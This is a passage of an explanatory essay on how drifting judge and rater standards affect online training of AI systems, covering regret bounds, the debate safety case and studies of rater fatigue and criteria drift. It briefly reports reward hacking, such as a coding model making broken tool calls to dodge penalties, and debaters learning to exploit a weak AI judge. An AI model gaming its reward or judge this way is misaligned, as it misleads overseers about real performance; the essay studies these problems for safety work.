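# Drifting overseer standards, rater fatigue and dynamic regret

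## Training against a judge whose standards can move

Online training updates an AI system while people are using it, with the aim of improving it. In each round, the system produces an output, a judge scores it, and the developers update the system to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The judge, also called the overseer, may be a person, a crowd of users or another AI model standing in for people. The judge's standard is the rule, written or unwritten, by which it scores outputs at a given time. In practice, this standard can change because raters tire, reading outputs changes what they look for, developers rewrite their rubrics, and companies swap one AI judge for another. Much of the theory nevertheless treats the standard as fixed. Here, drift means any change in the standard, gradual or sudden, whatever its cause or merit.

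The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, in this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that collects billions of tokens of user interaction, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it against test suites and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The rules for computing the reward have changed at least twice. At first the team discarded any example containing an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since those calls were never penalized, and the team began counting them as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The team changed the reward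 again to stop the rate of editing from collapsing. Both changes look like repairs, but they also changed the standard, since the same behavior, such as a broken tool call, could now be judged differently.

### Losses, comparators and regret

Online learning theory models such a process as a game. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) describes a version with T rounds. In round t, the learner commits to a choice x_t, incurs a loss ℓ_t(x_t), and receives some feedback on the loss function before the next round. For an AI system, the choice is its current policy, meaning its way of turning inputs into outputs, and the loss is high when the judge dislikes the result. The theory makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so an adversary may even choose them to make the learner fail.

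A raw total of losses says little in such a game, because the rounds might have been hard for anyone. So the theory measures the learner against a comparator, which is a policy, or a sequence of policies, facing the same losses. Static regret uses the best single policy in hindsight:

static regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − min_u Σ ℓ_t(u)

Here u stands for one policy kept through all T rounds. A learner does well by this measure if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss then approaches or falls below that of the best fixed policy. Convex losses are bowl-shaped, so following the slope downhill leads to the minimum. If their slopes are also bounded, ordinary gradient descent achieves regret of order √T.

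Dynamic regret lets the comparator change every round:

dynamic regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t)

If all the u_t are the same policy, dynamic regret reduces to static regret, so a guarantee that covers every sequence u_1, …, u_T is strictly stronger than a static one. It is also harder to obtain, and the known bounds grow with the total distance between successive u_t. Orabona traces dynamic regret to Herbster and Warmuth (2001), although a 2003 paper by Zinkevich often gets the credit.

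Judges of language models often compare outputs instead of scoring them one at a time. The usual way to turn comparisons into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It gives each output a a hidden reward r(a) and, in the form that *RENEW* (2026) gives for training from human preferences, sets the probability that the judge prefers a to b at

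P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

The probability that the judge prefers a to b depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b). A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives about 73%, and 2 gives about 88%. Developers fit r to recorded comparisons by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises assigning low probability to the judge's actual verdicts. They then train the system to produce outputs with high r.

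A judge whose standards change causes trouble here because r does not depend on time. Suppose a judge prefers a to b 90% of the time in the first half of the data and 10% of the time in the second half. The best single fit to the pooled comparisons gives a and b equal reward, which does not describe the judge in either half. Some changes do not show up in comparisons. If a judge becomes stricter and marks every output down by the same amount, the differences between rewards stay the same, and so do the preference probabilities.

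### The low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, proposed in 2021 a setting in which safety would depend largely on online training. He wanted to separate finding a good objective from making a system robust enough never to fail disastrously on an unforeseen input. He therefore assumed low stakes, meaning that people care about the system's average behaviour over long periods and no small number of decisions can do much harm. This assumption is restrictive because it requires, for example, that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or seize resources faster than people can retrain them.

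The system receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and produces outputs y[1] to y[T]. U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at time t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later time. The number ρ bounds the difference in utility between any two outputs at one time, so a single decision can reduce expected utility by at most ρ. The number k is the retraining latency, meaning that developers can train on all data up to time t before the system has to act at time t + k. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where the O omits a constant factor.

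If the constant and ρ are both 1 and k = 10, the permitted shortfall is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The permitted shortfall per decision therefore falls the longer the system runs. If one decision can do a thousand times the damage, the bound grows a thousandfold and may exceed everything at stake, which would make it useless.

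A system trained once and then released may fail on questions unlike those it trained on. Online training can cope with a change in the inputs because the developers keep training on the decisions that actually arise. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, but its bad decisions enter the training data with their scores, and later updates correct them. Since no decision does more harm than ρ, the total harm during the adjustment is small.

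The aligned model's output at time t is y*[t]. Outputting y[t] and being aligned from then on has the same result as making the aligned choice at time t + 1, so U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y*[t+1]). Summing over the rounds cancels the intermediate terms, so the total shortfall equals the sum of U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]). That sum is a regret, and a learner with a √T regret bound meets the goal.

Christiano acknowledged that the argument assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so the √T bound does not strictly apply to them. He replied that poor optimisation limits the aligned model as much as the actual one, so the right comparison is with the best *learnable* model. He also assumed a perfect objective, one that computes the utilities U[t] exactly, but conceded that nobody has one, if only because the right decision may depend on facts that take years to emerge.

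The remaining gap matters most for a moving standard. The usual regret bound assumes a fixed comparator, but Christiano's comparator, M*[t], is an aligned model that is competitive with the current model M[t], so it changes as the system improves. He did not think this was a serious problem. He said similar methods give bounds against the best *transformed* version of the actual model. A bound against the single most capable aligned model at the end of training would also be enough, he said, though he expected it to be somewhat harder to get.

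The reply is reasonable for the case he had in mind, where the comparator moves because the system becomes more capable. It does not obviously extend to a judge whose standards change. U[t] varies with time because the world looks different at different times, but what counts as good stays the same throughout. If a real judge's verdicts replace U[t], the comparator can also move because the judge's standards change, a possibility the original argument does not address.

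### Where the debate safety case needs a steady judge

The most detailed attempt to build on this setting does include a real judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. The system is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre that sends out a paper after perhaps 12 hours and is then reset. The developers train the agent by debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who won. In practice, the judge is a model that simulates human judgement.

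The sketch depends on four claims: training has brought the debaters close to optimal play; under optimal play, the system errs in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases; the error rate does not drift above a somewhat larger ε during deployment; and the deployment can tolerate errors at rate ε. Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this form. They name several gaps, including the lack of assurance that the debaters will use their best strategies.

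The third claim involves online training. Debate continues during deployment, every answer and action gets a score, and every k steps the developers retrain the models on the same reward function as before. The pressure towards honesty should then be the same in deployment as it was in training. But the reward function includes a judge, so if the judge comes to favour different arguments, the function changes even if its code does not.

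The second claim needs a steady judge too. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in judging to wash out over the course of training and worry only about systematic ones. Their reasoning holds for random errors, since a judge who picks the wrong winner at random in one debate out of ten still rewards the better side in the other nine. But if the same share of errors favours one kind of argument, training will teach the debaters to use it. Drift is a systematic error, because a judge who has grown laxer errs in the same direction on item after item. So the safety case needs evidence that systematic error is bounded, both in human judgement and in the simulation relative to the humans. A trial run before deployment can supply that evidence only for the judge as it was during the trial.

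There is experimental evidence that human judges' errors have a direction, which undercuts the hope that they are mostly noise. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, using anchoring, logical fallacies, professional jargon or sheer length. They did this to both true and false sides. Verdicts shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though none of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure probably overstates the effect in ordinary debates. Each participant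 gave only one verdict, so the study cannot show change over time. Training can make matters worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge raised the judge's accuracy on mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit it.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues suggest a continuous version of their overall claim, a regret bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The first term is Christiano's. The second comes from the imperfect training signal and grows in proportion to T. With ρ = 1, k = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and constants of 1, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 100 after 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions, both are 10,000. After a hundred million, the second is ten times the first. Retraining more often reduces k but does not change the second term. ε′ is a single number, fixed at the end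 of training. If the judge deteriorates afterwards, the natural replacement for ε′T is the sum of the error rates in all the rounds, which nobody can know in advance.

UK AISI's alignment team wrote in its May 2025 research agenda that online training can prevent dishonesty from arising under a shift in inputs "with an appropriate reward model". The same agenda lists systematic human error as an open problem. Under the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one commenter feared that debaters would push the judges, human or simulated, into questions they had never had to consider and would answer badly. A reply suggested keeping the questions similar and training the simulated judges online as well. That might keep the judges competent, but their standards would then move by design, and the promise to retrain on the same reward function would need restating.

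### A judge who changes sides halfway

A learner's regret can depend heavily on the choice of comparator. For example, a judge might prefer style A for 500 rounds and then style B for 500, with a loss of 1 for each output in the dispreferred style and 0 otherwise. Any fixed policy, always A or always B, has a total loss of 500, while a comparator that switches from A to B when the judge does has a loss of 0.

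| Learner | Total loss | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays A | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Tosses a fair coin every round (on average) | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Plays A, switches to B 20 rounds late | 20 | −480 | 20 |

The learner that never reacts has zero static regret because it matches the best fixed policy exactly, yet it displeased the judge in every one of the last 500 rounds. The learner that switches late has a static regret far below zero, but only because the best fixed policy is too weak a benchmark when the judge's standards change. Dynamic regret is the better measure here, and for the late switcher it is 20, the loss from noticing the change late.

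Even a learner that keeps updating its guess can get this result. Orabona opens with a game in which the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps static regret below 4 + 4 ln T for any sequence, which is about 32 for a thousand rounds. If the number is 0 for 500 rounds and 1 for the next 500, the best fixed guess is ½, with a total loss of 250. The running average loses about 251, so its static regret is only about 1, well within the guarantee. A learner that repeated the previous number would lose little more than 1 in total.

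*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a result close to this example, for a user whose preferences switch at most K times. A policy that never uses feedback after acting makes a number of mistakes proportional to T, even with a single switch, because its actions cannot depend on when the switch comes. If every switching time is equally likely, the best schedule fixed in advance is still wrong in about a quarter of the rounds. A policy that updates at its first error after each switch makes a number of mistakes proportional only to K. The proof assumes unambiguous rounds and feedback that identifies the right action, but a tired or inconsistent judge does not reliably provide either.

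So far, losses in the example have been measured by the judge's current preferences. Now suppose that A is an answer with its sources checked, B is a fluent answer without checked sources, and the judge switched to B because of fatigue. The people running the training still want A. By their standard, the learner that always played A has lost nothing, while the learner that adapted after 20 rounds has lost 480, because it produced B for the last 480 rounds. This reverses the ranking of the two learners, even though their outputs and the judge's verdicts are unchanged. Low dynamic regret means that the learner keeps agreeing with the judge as the judge's standards change. Whether that is desirable depends on why they changed, which can't be determined from the losses.

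### Inputs, system and judge

A deployed system's average score might fall from 0.8 to 0.7 over a month because users started asking harder questions, because an update made the system worse, or because the judge became stricter. In the last case, the same outputs would have scored 0.8 a month earlier. Continued training is a sensible response to harder questions, and it can repair a bad update, although restoring the earlier version may be quicker. If the judge has changed, continued training moves the system towards the new standard, so someone should first decide whether that is desirable. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in commercial monitoring, where a falling score may lead a team to roll back a working product or to dismiss a real fault as a quirk of the judge.

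This suggests starting with measurement, because a change in the judge goes unnoticed until someone has it score known items again. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check on an AI judge that screens explanations of recommendations. Human raters label a fresh sample of about 300 explanations, and the team compares the judge's labels with theirs. The paper warns that a judge aligned at deployment will not stay aligned, yet in its own large online trial the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement every week. The rate of drift therefore has to be measured case by case.

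The next step is attribution, which means checking whether the judge itself has changed. Agreement between judge and raters on fresh outputs can fall because the outputs have become harder to judge, so Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of items with frozen human labels. New inputs or a worse system can't affect this set. If the judge did change, the people responsible have to decide whether they have good reason to accept the new standard (a legitimate revision) or should correct the judge and keep the old one. Tracking comes last, because it makes sense to ask how quickly the system can follow a standard, and how much loss it will incur on the way, only if that standard is worth following.

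## How human raters' standards shift

Suppose a rater is scoring answers that each deserve a 6 out of ten. If the rater is tired, some get 4 and others 8, though the average may stay near 6. If the rater grows stricter, the scores fall from 6 in the morning to 5 by the afternoon. After reading several excellent answers in a row, the rater may give the next one a 7 and return to 6 a few answers later. If the rater decides partway through that answers should cite sources, those without sources drop to 4 while the rest still get 6.

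Fatigue, severity drift, carry-over from earlier items and a change in criteria affect scores in different ways. Fatigue scatters the scores or leads to shortcuts such as repeating the same label. Severity drift shifts the average score. Carry-over makes neighbouring scores more alike, and a change in criteria affects only outputs with the feature being judged differently. This matters for training because, as with the debate judge, only scattered errors tend to average out. In real data these effects overlap, so it is easy to mistake one process for another.

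### Fatigue

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) asked three native Setswana-speaking students to label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round of 65 tweets, the students worked through seven batches of 500, each at their own pace. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by labelling at random. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, that means two annotators gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and about 68% at the end.

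The researchers also looked for what they call autopilot, in which an annotator repeats a label without thinking. They measured how many identical labels each annotator gave in a row, on average. This rose from about 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, steadily for two of the annotators and less consistently for the third. Runs of five or more identical labels also became more common for the same two annotators from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement fell most.

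This is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because attentive annotators also produce runs of the same label. If tweets arrive in random order and p is the share of each label, the expected run length is 1/(1 − Σp²). The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so the expected run is 1.6. If only 5% of a batch were positive and the rest were split evenly between negative and neutral, the expected run would be 1.8. A modest change in the mix of tweets could therefore produce much of the observed rise in run length.

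Speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The annotators went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotator's labels on the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute and 0.65 for tweets where more than a day passed.

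It is hard to say what this time gap measures. The students finished the first two batches at nearly the same time, but the average gap in the last batch was over 20 days, so the gap grew as other things changed too, including how close the students were to their exams. The annotators could not see each other's labels, but three people who label the same tweet within a minute may well be sitting together and talking. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral (1,448, against 420 between positive and neutral), and these became more common in later batches. Tired annotators might produce this pattern, but so might alert ones who had come to draw the line in different places. Without reference labels, there is no way to tell which annotators' standards changed.

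A controlled experiment gives cleaner evidence that long hours affect rating. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, assigned 72 raters of spoken English to four schedules that varied in shift length and session length. The raters scored about 14,000 recordings from the TOEFL test, including 5,446 with known correct scores. Those on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, more consistent and more productive. A six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions gave the best results. But accuracy was high overall, so the experiment supports scheduling breaks more than it supports distrusting all of a tired rater's scores.

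Fatigue seems to have a small effect in routine work. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to school test answers that experts had already scored. These answers were mixed in with ordinary work, so raters did not know which ones were checks. The average error was about 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 2, and evening-shift raters' errors were 0.012 points larger than those of day-shift raters (95% credible interval 0.001 to 0.023). This comparison does not isolate fatigue, because raters chose their own shifts and the evening shift lasted 3.75 hours, compared with 6.5 for the day shift.

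The most famous study of tired judges is poor evidence for the size of any fatigue effect. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come last in a session. Glöckner later showed by simulation that judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce a similar pattern, because favourable rulings take longer.

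People who approve the actions of AI agents can also stop judging each action. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This looks more like a switch from checking every step to watching for trouble than like fatigue. It still changes what the data mean, because a human may not have looked at an action that went unchallenged in an experienced user's session, whereas a beginner has usually looked at the actions they approved.

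### Severity drift

Exam boards have studied severity drift for decades, because a student's mark should not depend on the day someone read the essay. Their results are mixed, but most effects are small. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) reviews earlier work and cites one of the larger effects, from a study by Congdon and McQueen in which severity differed between days by 0.14 of a score point, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It also cites *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011), which found no drift in severity.

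Raters' standards can drift toward the correct standard as well as away from it. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report for England's National Assessment Agency, followed markers of a national writing test through a series of checks against an expert panel's marks. Most changes were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, though, experienced markers had become more lenient by a quarter of a mark by the fifth check, and new markers by half a mark. Both groups had started out too severe, so the drift brought them closer to the panel, an improvement that a rising average alone would not have shown.

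Studies covering several years found similar results. Zupanc and Štrumbelj studied 221 raters who marked 38,910 essays in Slovenia's school-leaving exam between 2010 and 2014, and found no discernible trend in severity or reliability as raters gained years of service. Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, summarised its own researchers' work in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019). Between 2016 and 2018, the severity of English scoring shifted in different directions for different kinds of question, but the cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

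Individual raters' standards can shift even when the group average is stable. Palermo found no collective change in accuracy over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day. This variation may be tolerable in an exam with hundreds of raters, since some are lax when others are strict. It is more of a problem when a small team labels the outputs for a specialised model, or when a single expert judges all the outputs of one kind.

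Raters also differ in lasting ways. In the Slovenian data, the correlation between a rater's severity in one year and in another was between 0.37 and 0.55, and 95 of the 221 raters were always lenient or always severe in the years they took part. In Leckie and Baird's study, the most lenient markers gave almost 4 points more than the most severe on a 30-point scale. If an AI company replaces half of its raters, its average standard may therefore shift even though no individual rater has changed.

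These findings are reassuring about trained and supervised raters, but they may not apply to everyone who labels data for AI systems. Palermo's raters had to pass a qualifying test, and afterwards about one answer in twenty was a hidden check. Supervisors audited the raters who did badly. The markers in the Bristol report knew that they could lose their jobs for poor marking. These controls may have kept drift low, in which case a labelling project without them should expect more drift.

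The Slovenian analysis is also limited because it can detect raters drifting apart but not a shift they all share. No expert scores existed for the essays, so Zupanc and Štrumbelj inferred each essay's quality from the marks it received, and they set the average bias of all raters to zero. If every rater had become two points stricter in 2013, the model's estimates of essay quality would have been lower for that year. Statistical models of severity drift can find a shared shift only if some items have a fixed reference score, as Palermo's did.

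### Carry-over from earlier items

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a rater's recent scores affect the next one. The data were 146,727 scores from an English exam in China, in which 88 raters marked 67,500 essays over five days. The marking system handed out essays at random, so a good essay was no more likely to follow good ones than bad ones. For each score, the researchers counted how many of the same rater's previous nine scores were high (16 or more out of 20). They also controlled for the student's results on other parts of the exam.

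An essay that followed nine high scores scored about 1.8 points higher than it would have after nine scores that were not high. That is 40% of a standard deviation, but nine high scores in a row almost never happened. In the more common case of four high scores instead of one, the difference was about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation. Psychologists call this pull toward earlier scores assimilation. Earlier laboratory experiments had mostly found the opposite, a contrast effect in which a mediocre essay looks better after a poor one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assimilation outweighs contrast when experienced raters work fast and half automatically on very similar texts.

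The carry-over effect varied widely among raters. For the most susceptible rater, nine high scores added about 4.5 points to the next essay's score, while seven of the 88 raters showed no clear effect. More experienced raters were less susceptible. Raters who often disagreed with their colleagues were more susceptible, so carry-over could serve as an early sign of careless rating.

Slow severity drift can look like carry-over. A rater who is lenient all Tuesday will have many high scores among the previous nine and will also give the next essay a higher score, even if no essay influences the next. Pauses can help distinguish the two, because carry-over should fade when the rater pauses, while a change in severity should persist. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Attali on another large exam in which longer intervals between ratings were associated with weaker assimilation, which suggests that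 at least part of the effect is carry-over.

In AI training, the effect of carry-over depends on the order in which raters see outputs. If a rater grades all the outputs from one version of a system and then all those from another, the better version's good outputs raise each other's scores, and the gap between the versions looks larger than it is. Shuffling the outputs removes most of this bias without adding work. Neither version then gains much on average, and carry-over mostly adds noise.

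### Criteria that change through grading

People who judge the outputs of language models often don't know in advance what they want, unlike the raters discussed so far, who knew what they were looking for but applied it unevenly. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a test of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's outputs. The tool suggests criteria, the user edits them and grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool picks the checks that best match the grades.

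Nine developers who had built products with language models each used the tool for up to 40 minutes. Most worked on a task in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered their criteria through grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

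Five of the nine participants changed their standards in two ways. They added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hashtag symbol, listing "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to decide whether a rule against hashtags covered that case. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

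Criteria drift leaves a dataset with two standards, because the early grades reflect criteria that the grader has since given up. Several participants realised this and wanted to change their earlier grades, much as teachers regrade the first essays in a pile after revising their marking scheme. One participant, however, twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, in order to stay consistent with previous grades. Such a grader would do well on a test of consistency, but the labels would no longer reflect the grader's judgment.

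It is unclear whether criteria drift improves or worsens a standard. The hashtag case looks like refinement, since the original rule did not cover the situation. The proper-noun case is more doubtful. The two participants may have realised that their rule was too rigid, or they may have lowered their demands to what the model could deliver. If they lowered their demands, they overfitted the criteria to the outputs, so the criteria describe what this model produces rather than what a good answer needs.

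Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. Experts in nutrition and in mathematics teaching, ordinary users and five language models each wrote criteria for answers to a set of questions, first after reading only the question and again after reading a model's answer. The criteria drifted between the two stages, and they converged because all three groups now wrote about features present in the answer. Experts still added criteria in response to errors, and ordinary users in response to gaps. The language models did neither, so Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone may fit the criteria to flawed answers.

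Seeing outputs helps people discover problems but also narrows their attention to what is in front of them. Writing down some criteria before anyone reads an output preserves a record of what people originally wanted. Revised criteria can also be tested on outputs from a different system. If they separate good answers from bad there too, they are less likely to just describe how the first system tends to answer.

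Raters' standards would probably keep shifting even in longer grading sessions. Shankar and colleagues doubted that their participants' criteria would have settled after another hour or two, because the participants were adapting those criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that existing law does not answer. Online training makes settling even less likely, because each update can produce kinds of output that nobody has graded before.

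### When bad outputs become rare

Successful training makes the kinds of output that raters reject rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that when bad examples become rarer, people may widen their idea of what counts as bad. In the simplest experiment, participants judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue.

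The same thing happened with less trivial judgements. Participants rated computer-generated faces as threatening or not, and for some of them the researchers reduced the number of threatening faces partway through. According to Scientific American, independent raters had already placed the faces on a scale of threat, so the researchers knew that the faces had not changed. By the end, participants in this group were calling fairly harmless faces threatening. In a third experiment, people rejected innocuous research proposals once unethical ones had become rare. Neither warning participants about the effect nor paying them to resist it prevented it.

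A rater of AI outputs who behaved this way could make training look useless. In an extreme case, the rater always flags 10% of outputs as harmful. At first, 10% are harmful by the rater's original standard. Later only 2% are, but the rater still flags 10%, so at least four out of five flagged outputs would have passed before. The measured rate of harm doesn't fall, and further training pushes the system away from outputs that used to be acceptable. Developers may want the standard to become stricter, but then they can't also use the share of flagged outputs to measure improvement.

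Research on visual search had long found that people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, as tumours are in screening images, because they demand more evidence before they say that one is there. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile this low-prevalence effect with the opposite finding, that people's concepts widen as examples become rare, and found that much depends on feedback. Participants who were told after every judgement whether they were right became stricter about calling something a target as targets grew rare. Those who got no feedback tended to become looser, though less reliably.

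*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) repeated the comparison with more realistic material. On a medical image-labelling app, 803 people, many of them medical students, judged whether pictures of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, and either half or a fifth of them showed melanoma. With feedback, people needed more evidence to call something a melanoma in the blocks with fewer melanomas, and they missed more of them. Without feedback, the threshold moved slightly the other way, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.47).

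The effects of feedback also lasted. After a block in which melanomas were rare, people who had received feedback stayed cautious about calling a picture melanoma in the next block, however common melanomas were there. The shift was as large in the second half of that block as in the first, and the delay between the two blocks, which could be a day or more, made no significant difference. Raters who move from a labelling job with few bad outputs to one with many may therefore keep a threshold that is wrong for the new job.

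*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake identity documents, likewise found that explicit feedback shifted people's thresholds when genuine and fake documents were not equally common. It also gives a possible explanation for the opposite effect. People without outside feedback may use their own answers as a guide, and if they notice that they keep saying "not blue", they may start to count more shades as blue.

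For AI training, the direction of the error should then depend on how much feedback a company gives its raters. Raters who never hear whether they were right may start to flag harmless outputs. Raters who are constantly corrected may let rare but serious failures through, which is the more dangerous mistake in safety work. The evidence for the second effect is stronger. Applying either result to AI outputs takes some extrapolation, because participants can judge a dot or a mole in a second or two, while raters of long answers have more to weigh and usually follow a written guideline. A practical precaution is to mix a steady share of known bad outputs into the raters' work, so that they still see bad outputs regularly even when users rarely do.

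### Shifts that raters share

Averaging over many raters reduces each rater's influence, but a change that affects all of them at once still shifts the average.

The clearest example of a shift in raters' standards is a change in their instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described one case in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team revised its instructions to the labellers who compared the model's outputs as it came to understand better what it wanted to measure. While collecting training data, it told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A careful labeller could therefore prefer a helpful but risky answer in the first phase and reject the same answer in the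 second, and anyone who later pooled the labels would see a contradiction even though the labeller had made no mistake.

Working conditions might have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters strained by long exposure to distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training on people's comparisons.

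This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as one. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material for long hours with little support. Much less is known about people who compare a model's answers. They could experience the same strain if they also rotate through moderation or labelling work, or if the prompts they see are about abuse, self-harm or violence.

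Their account of why averaging would not help does not depend on the psychological details. Let p₀ be the probability that an unaffected rater prefers answer a to answer b. Under strain the probability is p₀ + δ, and a fraction f of all labels comes from raters under strain. The average probability in the data is then

(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

The bias in this formula does not depend on the number of raters. If 20% of labels come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points to the preference for a, the average rises by 3 points, whether the company employs ten raters or ten thousand. Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the biased average. This holds even if the raters' random errors are independent, as long as strain pushes them in the same direction.

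Shared conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, which makes the shift harder to detect without making it larger. If 1,000 raters give one label each and work in groups of n, and ρ is the correlation between labels within a group, their labels carry as much information as 1,000/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among such raters, but with groups of 200 and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. For a pair of answers that raters normally split evenly, 1,000 independent labels have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points would begin to stand out. With the equivalent of 48 labels, the standard error is about 7 points, and the same shift would be too small to detect.

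Training can then enlarge a small shift. In the Bradley-Terry model, moving a preference from 50% to 53% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength λ, for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. If training finds the optimum under this penalty, a reward difference of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δr/λ). For a difference of 0.12, the odds rise by only 13% when λ = 1 but more than triple when λ = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, so these numbers show how sensitive the result is to the penalty and don't predict how a particular model will behave.

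Companies rarely record how their raters feel, so the proposed audit relies on indirect signs. An auditor would use timestamps to reconstruct how long each rater had been working, and the recent share of sensitive prompts to estimate exposure. The auditor would then check whether raters' preferences change with these two measures after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes. If they don't, the hypothesis loses support. The same records would also help detect ordinary fatigue.

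Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also derive five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditionally comforting answers grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires individual labelling records that AI companies do not publish. The other four predictions concern the finished models. For example, an affected model should be unusually comforting in reply to distressed users but not to neutral questions, and on borderline safety questions it should lean towards emotional support over a standard refusal. Outsiders can test these four on public models, but a positive result would be ambiguous because a company might have made its model comforting on purpose.

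## What changes when an AI judge or its rubric is replaced

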